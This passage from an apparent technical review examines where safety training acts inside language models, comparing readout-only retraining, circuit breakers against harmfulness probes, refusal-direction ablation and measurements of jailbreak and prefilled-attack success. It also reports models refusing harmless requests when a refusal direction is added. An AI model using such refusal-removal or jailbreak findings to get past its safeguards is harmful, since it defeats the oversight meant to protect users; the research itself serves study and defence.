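On refusals, the edit improved responses to harmless requests without worsening responses to unsafe ones. The AdvBench result didn't include a check on both kinds of request. The unmodified model called a tool almost every time, even when it didn't need one. The edit nearly halved the needless calls but also removed about a fifth of the needed ones. The share of correct decisions about tools rose from 57.0% to 66.1% with the edit, compared with 59.2% after DPO. The last row covers sycophancy, where a user rejects a correct answer without giving a reason or suggests a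 false answer. The edit achieved about 60% of DPO's improvement there.

In principle, the hidden state contained what the model needed to decide whether to use a tool. A linear probe on the full hidden state, before the reply began, predicted whether a tool was necessary with an AUROC of 0.939. Probes on eight coordinates along V and on eight random directions reached 0.810 and 0.711. But editing along random directions had almost no effect on behaviour, even when He and colleagues matched the size of the change in the logits. So even when a probe succeeds on certain directions, changing the readout along them may not change what the model does.

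HeadEdit differs from retraining the readout in three ways. It changes each token's row only along the chosen directions, by an amount determined by the old row, so it can't raise "Sure" and lower "Sorry" independently, as a retrained readout could. But HeadEdit is switched off after the first token, while a retrained readout has to work for the whole reply. HeadEdit also starts from models that have already been through alignment training, so its results concern the errors that remain and can't give s for the original training.

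The comparison with DPO by He and colleagues comes closer to a readout-only baseline. They measured how DPO had changed the logits on prompts not used for training. In Qwen3-4B, only 6.9% of this change, measured by its squared size, lay in directions that HeadEdit can produce. But a new linear map, fitted from the same eight coordinates of the original model's hidden state to the whole vocabulary, explained 57% of the variance in the change (43% for Gemma-3-4B). For the original model's ten most probable tokens, it explained 88%.

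That linear map is in effect a rank-8 change to the readout, distilled from the DPO model. DPO didn't change the readout itself, because the LoRA adapters were all inside the body, yet a small change to the readout could imitate more than half of DPO's effect on the logits. He and colleagues used the map only for analysis, not to generate text, so we don't know how much of DPO's effect on behaviour it would reproduce.

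### A probe as a rival to circuit breakers

A harmfulness probe is an even smaller readout, with one row of weights and a threshold. It became the rival baseline in a dispute over circuit breakers, the method that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced to stop jailbreaks. They argue that refusal training leaves the hidden states behind harmful output intact, so an attack that gets past the refusal can still reach them. Their method trains LoRA adapters on two sets of text. On harmful replies, the loss is

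ReLU(cos(h_new, h_old)),

which pushes the new hidden state until it is at right angles to the old one. On ordinary text, the loss is the distance between h_new and h_old, which keeps the model's other behaviour in place.

For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this lowered the average success rate across ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, from 38.1% to 3.8%. When attackers wrote the beginning of a harmful reply themselves, the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, hardly changed (8.05 to 8.00).

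Sceptics questioned whether this required changing the body. A model has to detect that a reply is harmful to disrupt the right hidden states, so a probe on the unmodified model might also detect the harm and block the reply. One critic gave a 70% chance that a well-made probe would match or beat circuit breakers on the same data. The comparison came out with its code about a month later, and the probe did much better than earlier defences but clearly worse than circuit breakers.

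The critic reran the experiments and found the probe reasonable. The probe used the best layer for each model, scored the tokens of the reply, took the highest score at any position, and was strongly regularised. It was mistakenly trained on less data than the circuit breakers, but this made little difference. Some of the attacks even favoured the probe, because the attacker optimised only against the language model.

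A remaining objection is that the comparison changed two things at once. Circuit breakers optimise a set of LoRA adapters throughout the model, while a linear probe has a few thousand weights, so the larger number of parameters might explain the difference. The proposed test was to train the same adapters together with a linear classifier, keeping the loss on ordinary text but replacing the rerouting loss with a classification loss. The critic had quickly tried a classifier with LoRA and got worse results than with the plain probe, probably because it overfitted. But that attempt left out the loss on ordinary text, which may prevent overfitting, so it doesn't settle the question. The critic still expected probes to perform as well as circuit breakers if as much work went into them.

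The same objection applies in reverse to Chen and colleagues' experiment. A full readout has more weights than a typical set of LoRA adapters, so its success could be due partly to its size. Limiting ΔW to rank 16 would leave Llama 2 7B with 16 × (4,096 + 32,000), or about 578,000, trainable weights. Repeating the distillation at several ranks would show how much of the result depends on the readout's size and how much on its position in the network.

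### Training a layer at the other end

Even if a new readout can imitate alignment training, alignment need not take place near the output. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, got a similar result by training a new layer at the input end. They placed a copy of the first transformer layer in front of the original layers and set the copy's output matrices to zero, so that at first it passed its input on unchanged. They then trained only this layer with DPO, keeping everything else frozen, including the readout. The new layer made up about 2% of the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B.

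The starting models had already learned from sample conversations to follow instructions. The table shows how often a judge model on each of two benchmarks preferred each model's replies to a fixed set of competing replies. One of the two, AlpacaEval 2, corrects for reply length. The share is the added layer's gain divided by the gain from full DPO.

| Win rate (%): start / added layer / full DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Share | Arena-Hard | Share |
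|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.8 / 11.5 / 11.4 | 1.01 | 2.0 / 11.0 / 11.6 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1 / 20.5 / 20.2 | 1.02 | 3.6 / 24.4 / 26.2 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.6 / 9.1 / 8.4 | 1.13 | 2.8 / 14.8 / 15.6 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.4 / 25.7 / 25.2 | 1.03 | 8.3 / 45.1 / 45.5 | 0.99 |

The sensible conclusion from these results is that a change in any one of several places can be enough to produce the same scores. If alignment were superficial because a readout can imitate it, then by the same reasoning these results would place alignment in the input. Few-shot learning research produced a similar pair of results, in which MAML adapted well through the readout and BOIL through the body.

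The added layer matched full DPO on win rates but not on every other measure. It lowered Qwen2.5 7B's second-turn MT-Bench score from 7.01 to 6.70, while full DPO raised it to 7.80. It also lowered the model's GSM accuracy from 82.2% to 72.7%. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) later used the same design to switch a reasoning model between long and short solutions, which suggests that an early layer can control more than conversational style. The paper's DPO results repeat the earlier ones, so they aren't an independent replication.

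The first of these two studies also trained existing layers one at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, training only the first layer raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 3.1% to 14.9%, while training only the last layer raised it to 4.0%. On Arena-Hard, training the first layer gave 24.8% and training the last gave 8.2%. In Ranjan and colleagues' unlearning experiment, by contrast, one layer at the end produced three quarters of the apparent forgetting.

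The layer experiment's result also seems hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' success in training only the readout, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Chen and colleagues started from models that had never learned to hold a conversation, so much of the gap was in how a reply begins. The starting models in the layer experiment had already learned that, and DPO had to improve the quality of their answers. Chen and colleagues' readout also learned from the full probabilities of a finished chat model, which provide much more information than a choice between two replies. And the layer experiment used one learning rate for every choice of layers, which may have suited the early layers better. Training only the readout of the layer experiment's starting models, once with DPO and once by distillation from the full DPO model, would separate the effect of the starting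 point from that of the training signal.

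## Measurements of what safety training changes inside the model

With a new readout, the base version of Llama 2 7B can refuse harmful requests as reliably as the chat version. But Meta's training could change every layer, and researchers who compare models before and after such training find changes in layers well below the readout. Some of these changes help cause refusals. The places where a model retrieves facts and the way it represents a statement as true hardly change.

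### Comparing weights, hidden states and parts

The simplest measurement is the change in the weights. For a weight matrix W, the update is ΔW = W_after − W_before, and its relative size is ‖ΔW‖/‖W_before‖. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports this ratio for two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In both models, safety training changed the deeper layers most.

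*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) shows that statistics about ΔW are easy to over-read. Altaf trained a small Qwen model with DPO on real preferences, and then again with half of the preference labels swapped at random, so that there was nothing to learn. Stable rank, a common statistic that is low when a few directions dominate the update, was 0.053 of its maximum with real labels, 0.055 with swapped ones and 0.436 for random noise. So a concentrated update isn't a sign of alignment. Altaf also found that the released fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B doesn't descend from the main release of its base model. The two sets of weights have a cosine similarity of 0.00, yet their difference has almost the same stable rank as a real update. These figures leave out the readout, so they can't show how much it changed.

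Researchers can also run both models on the same text and subtract the hidden states:

δ(x) = h_after(x) − h_before(x).

If training changed only the readout, δ is exactly zero at every layer when both models receive the same text, unless the readout shares its matrix with the input lookup. But chat models usually receive requests wrapped in a template that marks the user's turn, while base models receive raw text. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) counted how many directions capture 95% of δ on 200 harmful requests. The count was 2.0 to 3.9 times as high when only the chat model received the template as when both did.

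With matching templates, 12 to 17 directions out of at least 3,584 were enough. Contrasts such as English versus French also gave small counts, only two to three times as large, so a small count is not strong evidence on its own of a compact safety mechanism.

To find out what a change does, which neither subtraction shows, researchers move a hidden state, a direction or part of a weight update from one model into the other and see whether the behaviour changes.

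### An update that acts mainly on unsafe requests

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of such a change in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with the text to apply it to. The combination determines whether the input is unsafe, just as "design a cycle" is harmless but "design a bomb" is not. They then trained the models to output a special null token for unsafe inputs, comparing three safety training methods: fine-tuning on the safe answers, DPO, and an unlearning loss that also makes the unsafe answers less likely.

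They analysed ΔW mainly in the feed-forward networks of the last two blocks. Any such matrix can be written as

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ·uᵢ·vᵢᵀ.

Each term adds an amount along uᵢ proportional to the incoming vector's component along vᵢ. Unsafe inputs had much larger components along the leading vᵢ than safe inputs, on which the update had almost no effect. The directions uᵢ were also nearly perpendicular to anything the old matrix could produce, so the update added a new signal, mostly when the input was unsafe.

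Safety training separated safe and unsafe inputs into distinct clusters in the deeper layers, and the clusters were further apart after DPO or unlearning than after plain fine-tuning. Successful jailbreaks produced hidden states close to those of safe inputs, so the safety-training update barely acted on them.

Jain and colleagues tested whether the update ΔW caused the new behaviour by replacing the weights W with W + α·ΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 moved the clusters further apart. Raising it above 1 made the model trained with plain fine-tuning more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe inputs.

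Jain and colleagues found similar clusters when they compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with their chat versions on 500 instructions. The chat versions differ from the base models by all of Meta's post-training, so the clusters could come partly from ordinary instruction training. Because the researchers chose the last two blocks for the strong clustering there, the study isn't evidence that earlier layers stayed the same.

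### Facts, truth and refusal before and after post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) moved hidden states and directions between three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on sample conversations (SFT), and Meta's Instruct model. They also tested other model families, including Mistral 7B.

To find where a model retrieves a fact, Du and colleagues gave it a false statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding one from a true statement about Paris. If a replacement pushed the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that hidden state carried relevant knowledge. The maps of these effects for the base and Instruct models had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. Du and colleagues set the weaker effects to zero before comparing the maps, which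 may have raised the correlation.

Du and colleagues then swapped hidden states between models. Hidden states from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained models, but those from the post-trained models often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

The representation of truth carried over even better from the base model to the Instruct model. Du and colleagues defined a truthfulness direction as the average hidden state on true statements minus the average on false ones. A probe built from the base model's direction classified the Instruct model's hidden states with 81% to 99% accuracy on six datasets, always within four percentage points of a probe built from the Instruct model itself. Adding the base model's direction to the Instruct model's hidden states also flipped the Instruct model's verdicts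 about as effectively as adding its own direction.

The refusal direction is a model's average hidden state on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Removing it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

| Requests refused (%) | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no change | 99 | 98 |
| Harmful, own direction removed | 79 | 1 |
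| Harmful, base model's direction removed | 99 | 95 |
| Harmless, no change | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless, own direction added | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless, base model's direction added | 85 | 8 |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect in the Instruct model, and Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the direction. But when they added the base model's direction to the SFT model, the model refused 85% of harmless requests, which limits that conclusion. The base and post-trained models' directions also had low cosine similarity, but Du and colleagues chose the most effective layer and token position for each direction, and directions from different layers may differ for that reason alone.

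The base model already refused 21% of harmful requests before post-training, and adding its own refusal direction raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a chat model's refusal direction produced refusals in a base model. So the base model's later layers can already turn such a signal into a refusal, and training may mostly have changed which requests produce the signal and how strongly.

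Nakamura approached the refusal direction from the changes themselves, by taking δ on each harmful request and subtracting the average δ on harmless ones. The main direction of the result had a cosine with the chat model's refusal direction of 0.86 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.77 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.50 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Without the subtraction, the cosines were between 0.18 and 0.39. Some of this agreement follows from the arithmetic. The average of the subtracted changes equals

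r_after − r_before,

where r_after and r_before are the two models' refusal directions. If r_before is short, or already points the same way as a longer r_after, the result has to lie close to r_after. A high cosine therefore can't show whether training created the direction or strengthened an existing one.

A more informative test by Nakamura removed the three main directions of δ from the middle and later layers. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama. Removing three random directions left refusals at 94% or more. The changes in the body therefore contribute to refusal, though in Qwen and Llama they involve more than three directions.

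### Six preference methods and similar scores

Models trained with different methods can produce similar outputs but have different hidden states. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six training methods to three small instruction-tuned models in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They trained LoRA adapters only in the attention layers, which left the readout unchanged, so any difference in output had to come from the layers before it.

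They then trained a probe at each layer to tell the preferred reply in a pair from the rejected one. The table gives accuracy at the best layer before the slash and the score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, after it.

| Probe accuracy (%) / MT-Bench | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.4 / 6.33 | 89.0 / 7.35 | 76.6 / 4.84 |
| PPO | 84.7 / 6.23 | 89.0 / 7.37 | 76.6 / 4.94 |
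| SimPO | 84.6 / 6.62 | 89.1 / 7.33 | 76.6 / 4.59 |
| DPO | 80.3 / 6.45 | 84.7 / 7.39 | 76.7 / 4.70 |
| ORPO | 78.6 / 2.12 | 85.4 / 5.41 | 76.9 / 4.70 |
| GRPO | 94.6 / 6.36 | 94.8 / 7.35 | 81.8 / 4.69 |
| KTO | 95.8 / 6.31 | 97.0 / 7.28 | 92.2 / 4.70 |

On Qwen, every method except ORPO left the MT-Bench score within 0.07 points of the starting model's, while probe accuracy ranged from 84.7% to 97.0%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that KTO and GRPO make preferences easier to read from the hidden states, but DPO and ORPO often make them harder to read.

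The probe data may explain part of this. Sinha and colleagues took each probe's pairs from the version of the dataset that matched the training method. The KTO version consists of single replies labelled good or bad, so its "pairs" may be easier to separate for reasons unrelated to KTO. DPO and SimPO used the same version, so the gap between them is more trustworthy. Probing the untrained models on every version would show how much the data contributed.

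ORPO is the clearest case of outputs getting worse without a matching loss of information in the hidden states. It severely lowered Llama's conversation score, but the probe still identified the preferred reply 78.6% of the time, less than two points below its accuracy after DPO, which left the conversation score intact.

### Whether safety training survives later training

Developers often train a chat model further on reasoning or medicine, after which it complies with more harmful requests. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that such training masks the model's safety mechanisms without removing them. They mainly studied reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models on long worked solutions.

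Adding sample refusals to the prompt cut the rate of harmful replies on AdvBench from 29% to 1% in both the 7B and the 8B model, though accuracy on school mathematics fell by 11 points. Li and colleagues also removed weights that mattered for reasoning but not for a set of safety examples. This made both models clearly safer, while removing a random 20% of weights did not.

They then trained LoRA add-ons for 300 steps, without using any written refusals, to bring the hidden states on harmful requests closer to those of the pruned copy. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, the harmful rate fell from 45% to 1% in the 7B model, while mathematics accuracy fell only from 92% to 91%. The same method cut the harmful rate from 66% to 6% in a medical model and from 47% to 3% in a financial one.

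This is good evidence that the models could already refuse, but much weaker evidence that earlier safety training had survived. Li and colleagues note that DeepSeek's distilled models did not start from safety-trained ones. Another model, OpenThinker-7B, did, and its harmful rate fell from 43% to 0%. Recovery was about as complete in the 7B DeepSeek model, which had no earlier safety training to recover. DeepSeek's distillation data may have taught that model some refusals, though the URIAL prompt got base models to refuse without any training. A proper control would be to give a base model and its safety-trained version identical reasoning training, then compare how easily refusals return in each.

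### Traces of the training topic in unrelated text

Some training changes a model's hidden states even on text unrelated to what the model learned. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on a narrow topic such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged δ, the difference between the two models' hidden states, at each of the first five tokens in a middle layer.

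Adding a scaled-up copy of this average to the fine-tuned model's hidden states made it write about its training topic. For example, one model had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. With the average added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by starting to write about "cozy cat coffee". Minder and colleagues then gave the results to a GPT-5 agent, which could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. The agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no access to the hidden states.

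A readout-only change couldn't leave such a trace, because δ would be zero when both models are run on the same web text. The trace also affected the model's predictions. Replacing that component of the hidden states with the original model's value made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of the three models tested, better on web text. Minder and colleagues think the models had overfitted to a theme shared by every training example.

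Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind, and the agents also failed when the training data contained equal amounts of narrow material and general text. So the method can detect changes in the body, but a negative result is no evidence that the body stayed the same, especially for a commercial model trained on varied data.

### Why a readout can imitate a change in the body

Suppose training changes the final hidden state from h to h + δ, and δ is roughly a linear function of the original h, so that δ = A·h + c. The trained model's logits are then

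W·(h + A·h + c) = (W + W·A)·h + W·c.

The right-hand side is a new readout on the original body, with weights W + W·A and constants W·c. The two models produce identical outputs, although the body changed in only one of them.

Refusal could work this way. Suppose u·h measures how harmful a request looks to the base model, and r is a direction that makes refusals more likely. If training adds r in proportion to u·h, then A = r·uᵀ, which has the same form as one term of the update that Jain and colleagues described. Adding W·r·uᵀ to the readout's weights would have the same effect. The fixed shift that Minder and colleagues found is the case where A is zero. If that shift reached the last layer, changing the readout's constants could reproduce its effect, as with the common shift in Palit and colleagues' network.

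The imitation fails when δ depends on something that a linear function of the original h can't supply, which may be why Chen and colleagues' new readout did worse on mathematics than on refusals. It also fails for any method that measures the model's internal activations. A probe or monitor on a middle layer would detect the new clusters in a safety-trained model, but a readout-only model has the same middle-layer activations as the base model.

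The two kinds of evidence therefore bear on different claims.

| Claim | Comparing models before and after | Retraining only the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Training changed the body | Tests it directly | Can't test it with s, which depends only on outputs |
| The reported scores required a change in the body | Can't establish it alone | A high s counts against it; a low s after full training supports it |
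| The base model could already tell harmful requests apart | Probes of the base model can test it | A high s supports it for the kinds of request tested |
| Safety training survived later training | Needs a reference without the safety training | A recovery test needs the same reference |

Researchers have both kinds of evidence for Llama 2 7B, but a developer could still argue that the changes in the body make refusals harder to bypass. Testing the chat model and Chen and colleagues' readout-only model against the same jailbreaks would check this. If the jailbreaks succeeded equally often on both models, the changes in the body would have added no protection against those attacks.

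## Limits of the control in transformers

Retraining the readout is a bigger intervention in a transformer than in an image classifier. Llama 2 7B's readout has 131 million weights, compared with about 5,000 in a ten-class ResNet-18. A transformer's output also becomes part of its next input, and its last hidden state omits some of the information in the body. Some of these differences make s and r too high, and others make them too low.

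### A readout large enough to learn the task

Many newer models have larger vocabularies. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a vocabulary of 262,000 entries and a 31-billion-parameter model whose readout matrix has 1.41 billion weights. A readout this large can learn part of a task from its own training data, and the body then appears to have already contained what the readout learned. This makes both s and r too high. Subtracting the reference model's score removes much of the error from r, because the reference model gets an equally large readout, but s has no such correction.

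Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a check for this, the control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, which it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

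| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes label parts of speech about equally well, but they differ greatly in how much they can memorise. Limiting a probe's rank or its number of hidden units reduced memorisation while barely lowering accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to constrain a probe, did not reliably reduce memorisation in the nonlinear probes.

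In a random-label control for the recovery test, the labels have to be assigned to something that the training and test questions share, rather than to individual questions, because a readout can't apply a memorised answer to a question it hasn't seen. On TOFU, a researcher could assign each invented author a random word, train a new readout to answer some questions about the author with that word, and test it on the others. A high score would mean that a readout can transfer what it learns about an author from one question to another, which is the concern about Reisizadeh and colleagues' split. For refusal, the researcher could pick half of the topics at random, harmful or not, and train a readout to refuse only requests on those topics. If this works as well as training a readout to refuse harmful requests, a high s is weak evidence that the original body had already separated harmful requests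 from harmless ones.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike natural language because their random labels are fixed, so "love" is always a noun or always a verb and pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. The control score therefore depends on the body as well as the probe, probably because some bodies make it easier to recognise individual words. Researchers comparing two bodies should run the control task on both.

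A body with random weights is a useful baseline. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the middle of randomly initialised two-layer transformers and trained only the input vectors and the readout. The networks reached 100% on all four tasks: addition modulo 199, looking up a value earlier in the text, ten-digit addition, and checking whether parentheses balance. When only the readout was trained, they got 47.9% of the training sums right on modular addition but only 0.4% of new ones, no better than guessing. They scored 17.7% on looking up values and 27.3% on ten-digit addition.

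These failures are reassuring, because they suggest that a new readout can't make up for arithmetic missing from the body. But on the parentheses task a new readout scored 92.3%, the same as a fully trained network of that size, so a random body is enough for some easy tasks. Recognising AdvBench requests might be one of them, since many contain telltale words, and nobody seems to have checked. Training a new readout on a randomly initialised copy of the model would show how much of s comes from recognising words.

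Zhong and Andreas also found that their random networks memorised about 0.4 bits per trainable weight. At that rate, Llama 2 7B's readout could hold some 54 million bits, enough for about 3.6 million arbitrary choices from its vocabulary. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a tiny network, but the unlearning tests train on only hundreds or thousands of answers.

The obvious remedy is to allow only a low-rank change to the readout, so that the change in the logits depends on only a few numbers computed from the hidden state. This would also test Chen and colleagues' result. At rank 16, the largest Gemma 4 model has about 4.3 million trainable weights, 0.3% of the full matrix. Too low a rank will lower both s and r, so it makes sense to report results for several ranks.

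### Models that share one matrix for input and output

Many models have tied weights, meaning they use the same matrix to look up input vectors and to compute logits. Retraining that matrix also changes the first layer's input, so the body no longer computes what it did before.

Gemma 4 is a current example of a model with tied weights, according to a copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as tied and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 as untied. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 models are tied up to 4B and untied from 8B up.

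Retraining a tied matrix could make s far too high, because it also changes the input to the frozen body, and a frozen body can do much more when its input is adjusted. In Zhong and Andreas's random networks, training the token vectors along with the readout raised accuracy on new modular sums from 0.4% to 100%, and on looking up values from 17.7% to 98.5%, though the two matrices were separate. Retraining a tied matrix could also make s and r too low, by disrupting a body that learned to work with the old input vectors.

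Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied version of the language model OLMo-1B with an untied one. After a linear alignment, the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output matrix but only 0.53 with its input matrix. They traced this to gradients from the output side, which dominate early in pretraining. If output gradients also dominate when a researcher retrains the tied matrix, the loss will shape it for output, and the input vectors will change mostly as a side effect.

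To avoid this, the researcher can first untie the matrix by making a copy for the readout and freezing the original, which looks up inputs. For the largest Gemma 4 model, the copy takes about 2.8 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. In a recovery test, the frozen input matrix must come from the safety-trained model, because it is part of the body under test. The researcher can easily check that the body has not changed by running the same text before and after training the new readout, since the hidden states should be identical.

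Some published results already avoid this problem. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained separate copies of the readout. The three main models used by He and colleagues all have tied weights, but the researchers apply their edit while the model runs, without changing the stored matrix.

### When the new readout changes the text

When the model writes freely instead of scoring a fixed text, the first token that the new readout changes also changes what the body computes at every later position. In the bakery question, for example, a new opening led the base model to multiply.

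Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, measured the effect of a changed opening. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model trained on mathematics, they used reinforcement learning to train a single vector added to the last hidden state at every position. Apart from the rescaling step, this is the same as changing only the constants b, so it is a very restricted readout-only baseline. The vector closed over half of the gap between the base model and full training on six mathematics benchmarks.

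The vector worked mainly by making "To" more probable as the reply's first word. When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt, the base model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. So s is above 0.5 even though the frozen body did the mathematics. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the vector favoured "Step" and closed only a modest part of the gap.

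Randomness in sampling can also raise s. Sinii and colleagues mostly sampled replies at a temperature of 1, at which a model picks unlikely tokens fairly often. Among other things, reinforcement learning makes the model pick them less often, and a new readout can reproduce this effect by multiplying W by a constant greater than 1. Also scoring the models with greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token, separates this effect from the rest.

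Safety training may be especially easy to imitate through the first few tokens, because that is where it changes the model most. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. If the model gives the correct next token probability p, training pushes that token's logit up with strength 1 − p. Once a reply has begun with "Sorry, I cannot", even a base model gives high probability to the rest of a refusal, so later tokens contribute little to training. Lyu and colleagues prove that when p exceeds 1 − ε, the gradient of the token probabilities is smaller than C·√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the weights affect the logits. They argue that DPO and fine-tuning on refusals therefore both concentrate on the start of the reply.

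Their measurements support a milder version. On 256 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave the next token a much higher probability after the first few positions, but only roughly 0.5. At that value the bound equals C, so it guarantees no reduction. The push on the correct token is then 0.5, so later tokens still train the model, but less than the opening tokens do.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, compared aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests. The KL divergence between their predictions fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 by the twentieth token. The smaller later differences can still add up to more than the early ones. If the divergence stayed at 0.5 for the rest of a 200-token reply, the first ten positions would contribute at most 18 to the total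 and the other 190 about 95.

Those later differences can affect safety too. Bach and colleagues tested replies whose first four tokens an attacker had written. They lowered the logits of tokens that the base model preferred more strongly than the aligned model did, and the attack's success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. At later positions, the aligned model's logits already differed from the base model's in the safer direction, but often not by enough to stop the attack. Counting refusals in free generation would not have revealed this.

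A researcher should therefore score the models on fixed text as well as in free generation. At each position t of the same reply, the share that the new readout reproduces is

s_t = 1 − KL_t(trained ‖ readout-only) / KL_t(trained ‖ original).

The fixed text should include both the trained model's own replies and replies with openings the trained model would not have chosen. Another useful test is to give the original model the first few tokens of the trained model's reply and let it continue alone. If the original model then does as well as the readout-only model, the new readout contributed little beyond the opening.

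### Information that doesn't reach the last hidden state

The residual stream is the running vector that each layer of a transformer adds to. Attention in later layers can read information from the stream at earlier positions, but the stream's final value, the last hidden state, goes only to the readout. Pretraining therefore shapes the last hidden state only to predict the next token. Suppose a model retrieves the founding year of the World Health Organization as soon as it reads the name. The year may remain in the middle layers at that position, where later positions can use it, while the last hidden state there serves to predict a word like "was".

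A new readout reads from one position at a time, and only at the end of the stream. If unlearning blocks a fact before it reaches the end of the stream, r will be too low. Similarly, s will be too low as a measure of what the original body could distinguish.

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) measured how much probes miss by reading only the end of the residual stream. They trained more than 144,000 linear probes on classification tasks, at eight points within each layer they examined. In language models, the end of the last layer, where probes are usually placed, was rarely the best point. Probing every task at the same point, about 60% of the way through the network, recovered on average 86% of the gain available from using the best point for each task. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens, so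 the 86% figure doesn't directly apply to a readout at a single position.

In their image models, the best point to probe was most often inside the last layer's feed-forward network. The vector there is usually wider than the hidden state, so the probe has more weights, which may explain part of the gain.

Reisizadeh and colleagues dealt with depth by training a copy of the readout at every layer. A smaller alternative is the tuned lens, which Lopardo and colleagues use to compare layers. It keeps W fixed and trains only a linear map A_ℓ and a constant vector c_ℓ that translate the hidden state of layer ℓ into the form that the readout expects:

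logits = W·norm(A_ℓ·h_ℓ + c_ℓ),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. For Llama 2 7B, this has about 17 million trainable weights per layer, roughly an eighth as many as a new readout. But any suppression in W remains, so in a recovery test W should come from the original model. To cover earlier positions, the researcher can also read the hidden states at the name in the question, not just at its last token.

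Some information may be present in a form that no linear readout can use. In Samanta and colleagues' toy network, decision trees detected a feature that a linear probe could barely detect any longer. But when *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared linear probes with probes that had one hidden layer, on small networks trained to track things like nested brackets, the nonlinear probes did slightly better in some networks (0.852 against 0.804 in one case) and slightly worse in others. Nonlinear probes also memorise more, so they need a control task even more than linear ones do.

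### What a linear readout can't express

Even a readout with a billion weights has only D numbers to work with at each position, where D is the size of the hidden state. If the rows of a table H are the hidden states for many different contexts, the logits are

L = H·Wᵀ,

with one row per context and one column per token. The rank of L is at most D, which is usually far smaller than the vocabulary, so a model can't produce every possible set of next-token probabilities.

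*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) shows that even with two-dimensional hidden states (D = 2), a model can give the most likely next token its correct probability as precisely as desired, however large the vocabulary. For example, the rows of the readout matrix W can be arranged around a circle, with each hidden state pointing in the direction of its correct token's row. Moving the hidden state further from the origin then makes that token more probable.

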